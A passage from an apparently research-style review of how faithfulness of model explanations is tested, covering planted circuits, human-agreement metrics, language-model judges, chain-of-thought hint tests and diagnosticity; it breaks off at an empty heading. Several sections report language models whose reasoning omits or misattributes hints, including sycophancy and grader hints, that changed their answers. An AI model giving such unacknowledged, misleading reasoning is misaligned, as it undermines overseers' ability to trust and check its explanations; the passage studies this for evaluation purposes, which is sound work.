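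The planted tree also describes only which decision follows from which facts. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the copies store their rules as trees, so a test against this known answer can't distinguish a formula from a lookup table either.

### Models with known internal steps

A tester can also know a model's internal steps in advance by building them in. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that converts a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The correct explanation is then a circuit, the set of internal components that carry out the program. But most of the resulting weights are zero, so the model is very unlike one that learned from data.

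In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the network. They then swapped in that step's value from another input, in both the program and the network, and trained the network to change its output as the program did. In an earlier version of this training, components with no assigned step could still affect the output, so the known circuit could have been only part of the real one. They therefore also swapped the values of the unassigned components and penalised the network if its output changed. Those components can still make a constant contribution, which cannot be detected by swapping values.

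They used 16 of these models to compare methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat one version of a rival method, Subnetwork Probing. An earlier comparison had been much less conclusive, but it relied on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, which are less certain. Testing against known circuits can therefore show which method is better when that earlier kind of test can't, at least for the models in the benchmark.

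The ranking is harder to confirm for ordinary language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Gupta and colleagues offer indirect evidence. When they removed the components that ACDC had rejected, accuracy changed in their models much as it did in normally trained ones, and the resemblance was closer than for compiled models. However, the normally trained models were small networks that had learned the same simple programs.

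## Does agreement with human judgement show that an explanation is faithful?

Unlike white-box tests, human perception tests need no specially built task or model, only people. The tester either compares an explanation with the words that people marked as the basis for their own answer, or asks people to rate the explanation. *UNIREX* (2021) describes both as ways to measure plausibility, but Lyu and colleagues point out that researchers often take better agreement with people as a sign of greater faithfulness.

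### Comparing a rationale with marked words

*ERASER* uses token-level F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the rationale's words that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the rationale includes.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose annotators mark "great" and "love" in "Truly great film, I love it". The table lists F1 next to the invented classifier's results on the perturbation tests, where higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

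| Rationale | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.15 |
| "truly" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| "great" and "love" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| "truly" and "great" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |

F1 and sufficiency both rank "great" above "truly", while comprehensiveness ranks "truly" higher. Unlike F1, sufficiency ranks the pair "truly" and "great" above the pair that people marked.

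For importance scores, *ERASER* lowers a cut-off step by step and records precision and recall at each level. The area under the resulting curve is high if the marked words have the highest scores. The Shapley values get a perfect result, while the leave-one-out scores do badly because "truly" ranks first among them.

People don't always mark the same words. When *ERASER* compared individual annotators with the majority, the average F1 was 0.80 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The instructions also affect which words people mark. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, if the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could mark words only in the second. A model has to compare the two sentences, but a rationale that includes words from the first would lose precision when scored against these annotations.

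A free-text explanation has no marked words to match, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, so testers usually ask people for ratings or set them a task. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) tested rationales by asking people to predict the correct label from the rationale alone. The paper calls this a test of plausibility. In a simulatability test, people instead predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

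### The rule against human judgement

A tester can calculate F1 without running the model. If a different classifier gave a score of 0.95 to any review containing "film" and 0.50 to any other, the rationale "great" would still have an F1 of 0.67, while "film", the only faithful rationale, would have an F1 of 0.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, people can't supply the correct explanations to use as a standard.

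They also exclude correct labels provided by people, since a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes. For example, people would call the review "Truly great film, I fell asleep twice" negative and mark "fell asleep twice", but the invented classifier scores it at 0.95. A faithful explanation has to include "truly" or "great", which people didn't mark, so its F1 is 0. The test therefore penalises a faithful explanation of a mistake, which is what a developer would want.

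Finally, they rule out judging faithfulness by how well people perform when they use the explanations. They imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the maps of content words more convincing, so they would trust the model when it was right and make better decisions, even though every map misrepresented what the model relied on.

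Lyu and colleagues agree that human perception tests measure only plausibility unless the model reasons as people do. They add that if models always reasoned that way, nobody would need explanations. *ERASER* likewise says that its own F1 scores do not establish whether the model relied on the words in the rationale. The objection is therefore to using these scores as evidence of faithfulness, not to collecting them.

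### What human studies can establish

Explanations are supposed to help people, and only a study with people can show whether they do. Dembinsky and colleagues call such studies the gold standard for testing this. Lyu and colleagues also consider them crucial, because explanations are meant to help their audience understand the model better. A faithful explanation that nobody can follow would rightly fail such a study.

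Ratings are a weaker guide to usefulness than performance on a task. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and participants' cultural backgrounds. They also report that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. A high rating may therefore reflect trust rather than understanding. Hong and Roth measure usefulness with a more demanding task, predicting the model's outputs.

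Trying to make explanations more plausible can also work against the user. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that people explain things for several reasons, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade. Developers who reward a system for plausible explanations are rewarding persuasion, but the user may want to check the model. The paper calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue for this reason.

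### When agreement could be evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg's rule is strict, and agreement with people could still be informative if independent evidence showed that the model uses the same words as people. Suppose other tests had shown that a classifier relies on the words people would mark in 90% of reviews. A faithful method would then agree with people about 90% of the time, while a method that named random words might agree 10% of the time. Each agreement would multiply the odds that a method is faithful rather than random by nine.

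A method that reproduced what people would say, whatever the model did, would always agree with human judgement, so agreement can't distinguish it from a faithful method. This is a serious possibility for free-text explanations, because language models learn from human writing and can produce the reasons a person would give. It is less likely for gradients, which a tester calculates from the model without using any human explanations.

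Researchers can test whether models rely on the words people mark. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, treated the marked words as if they were a model's rationale and measured their sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They used six datasets and four types of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. For RoBERTa, the most accurate overall, removing the marked words lowered the probability of the predicted label by about 0.3 to 0.5 on average, so the words clearly mattered. But on five of the six datasets, keeping only those words preserved RoBERTa's output less well than the simpler models' output. RoBERTa may have used other words as well, or it may have handled fragments of text poorly.

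Some of the failures occurred because annotators missed relevant words. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997, the annotation omitted the album's title, and without it the model had almost no confidence in its original answer. In an abusive comment, an annotator marked one insult but missed a second, so deleting the marked insult changed the probability by only 0.001.

Other failures came from the measures. If a comment contains no personal attack, annotators have nothing to mark, and RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. An empty rationale therefore scores as almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the model's output on an empty input. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments are barely more informative than an empty text. The study's results also varied widely between models,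 datasets and labels, so evidence that one model uses human-like features doesn't justify relying on agreement with human judgement for another.

### Plausibility and faithfulness on the same explanations

A more direct approach is to measure both agreement with human judgement and faithfulness, then test whether they correlate. *ICE* (2026) did this on e-SNLI with GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B. It took rationales from attention weights and from gradients, measured their overlap with the words people had marked, and correlated that overlap with a perturbation-based faithfulness score. The six correlations ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, and none differed significantly from zero. Each used 351 to 493 examples, enough to make a true correlation above about 0.14 unlikely.

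An unreliable faithfulness score would also push the correlation towards zero, and this score may be unreliable. *ICE* reports how often attention-based rationales win a comparison, and treats a win rate of 50% to 55% as near random. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, they won 86.4% of the time when the tester deleted words, but 42.6% when the tester replaced them with retrieved text. The near-zero correlations are good evidence that high overlap with human marks doesn't predict a high score on this test, but weaker evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated.

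Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a positive relationship for free-text explanations. Their measure, Causal Faithfulness, uses activation patching:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its internal values.
2. Run it on an altered input, with a few words replaced so that the correct answer changes.
3. Repeat the altered run, copying in one saved value at a time, and record how far each one restores the original output.
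4. Do this for the answer and again for the explanation, then calculate how similar the two patterns are.

Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2: three sizes, each with and without training as a chat assistant. Models with higher Causal Faithfulness also tended to get higher plausibility ratings from GPT-4o, but the researchers urge caution because there were so few models.

This correlation is across models, whereas the correlations in *ICE* are across individual explanations. Chat training could produce a correlation across models without producing one across explanations. On common-sense questions, it raised Causal Faithfulness from 13 to 25 for the smallest model and from 18 to 39 for the middle one, and it also made the explanations more plausible. Within either model, the more convincing explanations might still be no more faithful than the rest. A user deciding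 whether to trust one explanation needs the correlation within a model, and the only estimates of it here are close to zero.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now often have a language model judge whether reasoning is faithful, which is much cheaper than asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies, because a judge that sees only the question, the reasoning and the answer has no more access to the computation than a human reader does. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), for instance, supports its faithfulness metric with a correlation of 0.92 between the metric and language models' ratings of 100 explanations. This shows that the metric matches what the models judge to be faithful, but they may be judging plausibility instead.

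A judge can do more if the tester supplies evidence about the model's behaviour. In a hint test, for example, the judge only has to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint already known to have changed the answer. Judges disagree even about this, but they can decide it from the text without having to infer hidden reasoning. The text alone can also show that an explanation is unfaithful. If the reasoning arrives at 7.2% and the model answers 4.67% without explaining the change, something that isn't in the text must have affected the answer. But a coherent argument doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because the model may have reached the answer in another way.

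*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with other tests on more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. Two experts labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful by looking for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. The table shows F1 scores for detecting the chains the experts labelled unfaithful, averaged here over all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

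| Method | Average F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 | 10 to 47 |
| Truncating the reasoning | 41 | 11 to 63 |
| Inserting a mistake | 45 | 15 to 67 |
| Judge that examines each step | 55 | 37 to 72 |
| Judge that examines the whole chain | 62 | 42 to 79 |

The judges did best, but the comparison favours them because they read the text, as the experts did, while truncation and inserted mistakes test how the model responds to changes in it. If a model ignored a coherent chain of thought, truncation could reveal this but the experts would probably miss it, so the benchmark would count truncation's correct result as an error. Shen and colleagues leave to future work whether the signs in the text match the model's actual decision process.

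The experts agreed closely, but only after they had discussed the difficult cases and discarded those they couldn't resolve. They called the reasoning unfaithful in 52% of cases where the answer was wrong and 23% of cases where it was right. Models may really be less faithful when they are wrong, or a wrong answer may make the reasoning look worse to a reader, and we can't tell which from the labels.

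Shen and colleagues also report that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in stronger models, and suggest that these models' explanations are more deceptively plausible. The whole-chain judge's average F1 was 74 for Llama 3.1 8B and 57 for GPT-4o mini. But F1 is lower when there are fewer unfaithful cases to find, and the F1 of random guessing also fell, from 40 to 26. The judge therefore beat guessing by nearly the same margin for both models, 34 and 31 points. The margin was 24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so only that model's result offers much support for the claim.

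In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted errors instead of relying on experts' impressions. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step correct, and had a language model rewrite one middle step so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones. In one task, the judge was given the solution up to and including that step and had to decide whether the step followed. In the other, it was given the whole solution and had to find the error.

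| Judge | Flags a planted error | Flags a correct step | Finds the planted error in a whole solution | Flags an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors in single steps, partly because it flagged so many steps as wrong, including many correct ones. Every judge also reported errors in at least 40% of the whole solutions that were error-free. These judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

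The judges also overlooked missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. The reference score was 2.2, although it came from GPT-4.1, which was shown the deleted steps, and not from people. The planted errors that o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with fewer mathematical symbols, and its comments on those steps often just affirmed that the step followed. A judge may therefore be closer to rating plausibility when the reasoning is in ordinary prose, as most explanations are.

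Even a perfect score on *C2-Faith* would show only that a judge can recognise valid reasoning. The explanation "This review is positive because it contains 'great', and nothing else in it matters except 'truly'", applied to the review by the person who fell asleep twice, is poor reasoning about the film but an accurate account of the invented classifier. Shen and colleagues found some evidence that the difference between valid reasoning and faithfulness matters in practice, since the judge that penalised errors step by step usually matched the experts less well than the one that assessed the whole chain.

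## Do different tests agree when they score the same explanations?

Studies that reach different conclusions about faithfulness usually differ in their models and data as well as their tests. To find out whether the tests themselves disagree, researchers have to apply several of them to the same explanations. Shanklin and colleagues proved that standard tests can rank two explanations in opposite orders, but their proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

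Disagreement among explanation methods is a separate problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often gave different explanations, as leave-one-out scores and Shapley values do for "truly" and "great". A faithfulness test is supposed to help people choose between such explanations, but it can't do so reliably if another test would reverse the choice.

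### Importance scores for images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and explained its outputs on all 10,000 test images. They used four explanation methods, among them SHAP and Gradient × Input, and added an edge detector as a control. They scored the maps with three perturbation-based tests:

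- AOPC comprehensiveness, which alters up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with the highest-scoring (higher is better);
- AOPC sufficiency, which starts with the lowest-scoring pixels (lower is better);
- a single-pixel correlation between each pixel's score and the fall in output when that pixel alone changes (higher is better).

Gradient × Input came first on comprehensiveness when the altered pixels took the average colour, and last on sufficiency. The edge detector had the best sufficiency score, although its maps can't be faithful to a network it never uses. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas the average colour destroys little information.

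The table shows how closely the tests agreed across images, as a range over the four explanation methods. In the last two rows, agreement would appear as a negative correlation, because lower sufficiency is better.

| Tests compared | Rank correlation | Sign if the tests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness with average colour, and with random colours | 0.58 to 0.77 | positive |
| Single-pixel correlation and comprehensiveness | 0.00 to 0.34 | positive |
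| Single-pixel correlation and sufficiency | −0.22 to −0.09 | negative |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 0.16 to 0.77 | negative |

The correlations in the last row have the opposite sign from what we would expect if the two tests agreed. For SHAP, where the correlation is 0.77, the map mostly did worse on sufficiency for the images where it did better on comprehensiveness. A likely reason is that some images are easy to disrupt, so the output falls a lot whichever pixels the tester alters. The raw scores would then partly measure the image instead of the map, which normalised AOPC tries to correct.

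Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a single test ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if the orders agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value for any test was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. A low alpha means that a method's average rank is a poor guide to whether to trust its map of the next image. It doesn't prove that the test is bad, because a method may really be more faithful on some images than on others.

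These results all come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that such tests can be inconsistent, and don't claim that the tests always are.

### Importance scores for tables of data

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) used one artificial dataset and four public ones, including credit records and spam emails. They combined three explanation methods with four baselines each, added random scores as a control, and ranked the results with three tests. One test, PGI, alters the *k* highest-scoring features and measures how much the model's output changes. Another, ablation, alters features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's performance declines.

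The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of one method's explanations across the dataset with the shapes that the other methods produce, without altering anything. The method that most resembles the rest scores best.

Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus among the tests, but their lists of the top three explanations for each dataset suggest that the main disagreement is between bottleneck distance and the other two tests, PGI and ablation. PGI and ablation produced the same top three combinations of method and baseline, in the same order, on all five datasets. Only four of the 15 places on the lists for bottleneck distance went to combinations that also appeared on the other two tests' lists. PGI and ablation did differ in their full rankings, so their disagreements must be below the top three.

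Bottleneck distance measures how typical an explanation is. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the candidates are poor, the one selected by this measure will probably be poor too. Its disagreement with the other tests is therefore weak evidence against PGI or ablation.

More worryingly, a single test can rank the same explanations differently when its settings change. On the spam data, Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare Integrated Gradients with different baselines. When PGI altered up to 11 features, the baseline that ranked best was a set of emails from the opposite class. From 12 to 41 features, a sample of the training data ranked best, and beyond that, the median of each feature did. With one kind of noise, random scores beat one of the real baselines. Barr and colleagues note that there is no theory for choosing *k*, the number of features altered.

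They also tried a case where the right order was known, using a simple model with known correct scores and attaching a growing share of the explanations to the wrong inputs. Only ablation gave steadily worse results as that share grew. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), which also found that metrics conflict, proposes diagnosticity as a general way to do this kind of check.

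### Several tests of written reasoning

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran existing tests of free-text explanations on 11 open language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Some tests apply to explanations that a model writes after its answer and others to its chain of thought, so only tests of the same type of explanation can be compared fairly.

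The results for GPT-2, the weakest model, show how the chain-of-thought tests can conflict. GPT-2 gave the same answer almost regardless of what the researchers changed. On e-SNLI, it passed the hint and paraphrase tests 100% of the time, because in this study both count an unchanged answer as a pass. It failed the truncation, inserted-mistake and filler tests every time, because those count an unchanged answer as a failure.

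The same conflict is milder in stronger models. The table gives rank correlations across the 11 models, calculated for this report from Parcalabescu and Frank's results on three tasks: e-SNLI, ComVE (where the model decides which of two sentences violates common sense), and a task about ambiguous pronouns. CC-SHAP is their own measure.

| Tests compared | e-SNLI | Pronouns | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
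| Inserted mistake and truncation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Inserted mistake and paraphrase | −0.93 | −0.61 | −0.76 |
| Inserted mistake and CC-SHAP | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.20 |

Inserting mistakes and truncating the reasoning rank the models in nearly the same order, but paraphrasing ranks them in close to the reverse order from inserting mistakes. Leaving out GPT-2 weakens this negative correlation only partly, to between −0.48 and −0.90. The models seem to differ mainly in how readily any edit changes their answers, although a model could in principle pass both the mistake and paraphrasing tests by changing its answer when the substance of the reasoning changes and keeping it when only the wording does.

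The choice of test could therefore change the answer to a practical question, such as whether training Llama 2 7B as a chat assistant made its reasoning on e-SNLI more faithful. After this training, the model's pass rate fell from 53% to 27% on truncation, from 57% to 27% on filler tokens and from 58% to 18% on inserted mistakes. But it rose from 1% to 38% on the hint test and from 47% to 71% on paraphrase.

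Chance accounts for some of the scatter. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on ComVE with seven of the models and found that scores on the existing tests varied a lot between runs, because the models wrote different explanations each time. But chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern of correlations on three tasks.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Each test edits the text a model reads and checks whether the model's outputs still fit together, without examining what happens inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might produce an answer and an explanation that match through two unrelated internal processes.

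The objection is decisive if an explanation is meant to describe internal steps, because outputs alone can't distinguish the invented classifier's formula from a lookup table. The objection is weak against a claim about what deleting a word would do.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, looks at how the model uses its input. It doesn't need any edited prompts written for the purpose, although it does mask parts of the input to estimate Shapley values:

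1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value φⱼ for the model's answer.
2. Divide it by the sum of the absolute values, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that answers and explanations are on the same scale.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input token.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets of averages, *a* for the answer and *e* for the explanation:

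CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σeⱼ²)

The CC-SHAP score is 1 if the parts of the input contribute in the same proportions to the answer and to the explanation, and it can fall as low as −1. Parcalabescu and Frank count it as a measure of self-consistency, though they think it comes closer to the model's workings than the other such measures do.

For the example sentence, the Shapley values of "truly", "great" and "love" are 0.10, 0.175 and 0.175. A system that drew on these words in those proportions while writing "The review is positive because it is short" would have a CC-SHAP of 1. Another system might write an accurate explanation, "Praise makes this film review positive, and 'truly' strengthens it", while drawing equally on "truly", "great", "love" and "film". Its CC-SHAP would be 0.84, because it used "film", which the classifier ignores.

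CC-SHAP doesn't check what an explanation states, so a false explanation can score higher than a true one. The example also casts doubt on Parcalabescu and Frank's view that similar contributions are necessary for faithfulness, since a word it needed only to make sense lowers the accurate explanation's score.

### Two verdicts on one explanation

Averages for whole models can hide disagreement about individual explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compares the verdicts of two tests on each free-text explanation. One is its version of the test that edits an explanation to support a different answer and then asks the question again. The other is the faithfulness score from LExT, a framework that Shailya and colleagues introduced in 2025, which averages three checks:

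- whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions generated from it;
- whether the model's prediction changes when it rewrites the explanation to support another answer;
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information once the important words are gone from the input.

Averaged across datasets and models, the two tests gave opposite results for about half of the explanations, even though the second LExT check closely resembles the other test.

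Part of the disagreement may come from the cut-off. LExT gives a score from 0 to 1, and the study counts only the highest-scoring quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. Suppose the other test passes half of the explanations. If the two tests were unrelated, they would disagree on half of them. Even if every explanation in LExT's top quarter also passed the other test, they would still disagree on a quarter, because the other test passes more explanations. Disagreement on about half of the explanations is therefore compatible with the tests being unrelated, but how much of it is due to the cut-off can't be determined from this figure alone.

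The explanations were also unusual because, in the study's main set-up, the models explained the correct answers to questions they had originally got wrong, rather than answers they had reached themselves.

The choice of test still affected accuracy when the study used the highest-rated explanations as worked examples in later prompts. Compared with choosing examples at random, choosing them by LExT lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.7 percentage points, while choosing them by the other test lowered it by 40.5 points.

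### Three readings of one hint test

Scores can differ even when the test and the text are the same. Young collected 10,276 responses in which a hint had changed a model's answer and used three classifiers to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Classifier | How it decides | Share counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | Searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
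| Pattern matcher with a panel | Accepts every match, then has three language models vote on the rest | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The panel can only add to the pattern matcher's total, so the panel version's total could not be lower. Comparing the panel version with Sonnet 4 is more informative. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that a professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also led to B. The pattern matcher finds a mention of the professor and counts the response as faithful. Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

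Young considers both readings defensible. A mention may be enough for someone who only needs a warning that the hint was there. But the model answered differently without the hint, so reasoning that credits an independent analysis is a doubtful account of why it chose B. Whether the reasoning treats the hint as a reason is more relevant to faithfulness than whether it mentions the hint.

Raw agreement between two classifiers can be misleading, since two that accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

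κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if the two classifiers' judgments were unrelated. For hints that appeal to deference (sycophancy), the panel version accepted 97.3% of responses and Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9%. At those rates, unrelated judgments would agree 53.7% of the time. The observed agreement was 56.5%, so kappa is only 0.06.

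| Type of hint | Responses | Accepted only by the panel version | Accepted only by Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

Of the 1,097 sycophancy responses that Sonnet 4 accepted, the panel version accepted all but two. Sonnet 4 was applying a stricter standard to the same kind of evidence. The kappa of 0.06 doesn't show that the two classifiers are unrelated, because kappa couldn't have been higher than about 0.064 given how many responses each one accepted.

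For grader hints, by contrast, the two acceptance rates were only 2.9 percentage points apart, yet the classifiers disagreed on 543 responses, about 19% of the total. Most of these disagreements cancelled out, so comparing only the two rates would have missed them.

The stricter standard also changed the order of the models. Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place, at 98.9%, to seventh of 12, at 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.67, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90, so they might agree closely or hardly at all. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was in the top two under both classifiers, and Seed-1.6-Flash was last under both. Young had no human labels to compare the classifiers with, so he could not establish which is more accurate.

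### Which comparisons are safe

The safest comparison applies one test, with identical settings, to several explanation methods on one model and compares their average results. These settings include the number of features altered, what replaces them, and the exact instructions to any judge, because Barr and colleagues and Young both found that such details can change the winner. Different papers rarely use the same settings. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported an acknowledgement rate of 39%, while two of Young's classifiers gave 74.8% and 94.8%. The prompts and model versions also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model.

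Two tests from the same family can disagree. Truncation, inserted mistakes and paraphrase are all perturbation-based tests, but a good result on truncation predicts a good result on inserted mistakes and a poor one on paraphrase. Comparing results from two tests in a family is reasonable only if both give higher scores for the same response from the model and earlier results show that they rank models or methods similarly.

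The evidence doesn't support comparing scores across families. These studies come closest to such a comparison when they correlate CC-SHAP with the inserted-mistake test, since CC-SHAP develops feature importance agreement, a condition from the axiomatic family. The correlations were slightly negative, and with 11 models they can't be distinguished from zero. In the previous section, agreement with human annotators was also almost unrelated to a perturbation-based score.

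The largest gap is that none of the five studies that compare tests here measured simulatability gain on the explanations it scored. They therefore can't show whether explanations that help an observer predict a model also do well when a tester edits the prompt or the reasoning. Testing this would require giving a simulator the same chains of thought that a tester truncates, for enough models to estimate a correlation.

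## Can a faithfulness test itself be tested?

If two tests disagree about the same explanations, one way to choose between them is to find out which is right more often. That requires explanations whose faithfulness the tester already knows, but testers normally learn this by running a test. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) calls this a paradox. To get around it, the paper uses pairs of explanations in which one is very likely, though not certain, to be more faithful than the other.

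### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity is the probability that a test gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. For a test F and two explanations *u* and *v*,

D(F) = P(F prefers *u* to *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v*)

To estimate it, a tester collects many pairs and counts how often the test rates *u* as more faithful. A test that gave random scores would be right half the time, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tester may have put a few pairs the wrong way round, but Chan and colleagues prove that if each pair has less than a 5% chance of this, the estimate will settle within 0.05 of the true diagnosticity as the number of pairs grows.

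A small example shows how strongly the result depends on the choice of *u*. The text is "Truly great film, I love it", and each explanation names one of its six words. The test is comprehensiveness, which is 0.15 for "truly" and 0 for every other word. The tester treats one word as the faithful explanation and compares it with each of the six words in turn, as if drawing the unfaithful explanation at random.

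| Word treated as faithful | Wins | Ties | Losses | Diagnosticity if a tie counts as 0 | Diagnosticity if a tie counts as ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truly" (highest leave-one-out score) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| "great" (joint highest Shapley value) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |

Comprehensiveness looks excellent in the first row and worse than chance in the second, although the classifier, sentence and test are the same in both. A tester who already trusts leave-one-out scores will conclude that the test works, while one who trusts Shapley values will conclude that it doesn't. Diagnosticity also depends on how ties are counted. A test that gave every explanation the same score would have a diagnosticity of 0 under one rule and 0.5 under the other.

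### Random scores as the unfaithful explanation

Chan and colleagues made their unfaithful explanations by giving each word a random number between 0 and 1. The more faithful explanation in each pair came from LIME, leave-one-out, the gradient or Integrated Gradients, which all at least use the model. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of two models (BERT and a smaller convolutional network, or CNN) and three datasets of film reviews and news. They also counted how many times each test runs the model to score one explanation.

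| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: add words from least to most important, and correlate their scores with the output | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between each word's score and the output without that word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete, most important first, before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
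| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need only five runs because the tester removes or keeps the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averages the results. The two correlation tests need one run per word, or about 193 for an average review in the longest dataset. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they have higher diagnosticity and need fewer runs. Their lead over monotonicity in diagnosticity is small, though, and monotonicity came first in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the smaller number of runs is the better argument for them.

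The 8.1% in the last row is low mostly because Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. Deleting one word rarely changes a label, so most pairs tie. If each tie counted as half a success, the figure could be at most 54%. The test is close to useless either way, because it seldom distinguishes the two explanations, not because it usually ranks the random scores higher.

Even the best test failed to score the supposedly faithful explanation higher in about a quarter of pairs. This may be partly because some of those explanations were less faithful than assumed. One of the methods used to produce them averages the numbers in each word's gradient, and Bastings and colleagues found that this averaging made the gradient much worse at finding a planted cue in BERT.

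Random scores are also easy to distinguish from a faithful explanation. An edge detector ignores the model just as completely, yet it had the best sufficiency score in the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues. A test can therefore rank faithful explanations above random scores most of the time and still favour an unfaithful explanation that has some structure. Researchers usually want to compare explanations of the same model from competing methods, which are even harder to tell apart.

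Diagnosticity also varies with the set-up. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of only 0.394 for its version of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for its version of sufficiency. "Soft" variants, which use the importance scores in the removal itself, reached 0.529 and 0.462. The improvement is statistically significant, but both figures are well below the 0.75 that Chan and colleagues found. Diagnosticity also differed more between tasks than between explanation methods, so a good result on film reviews is weak evidence that the same test will work on another task.

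### Two versions of a model with the same answer

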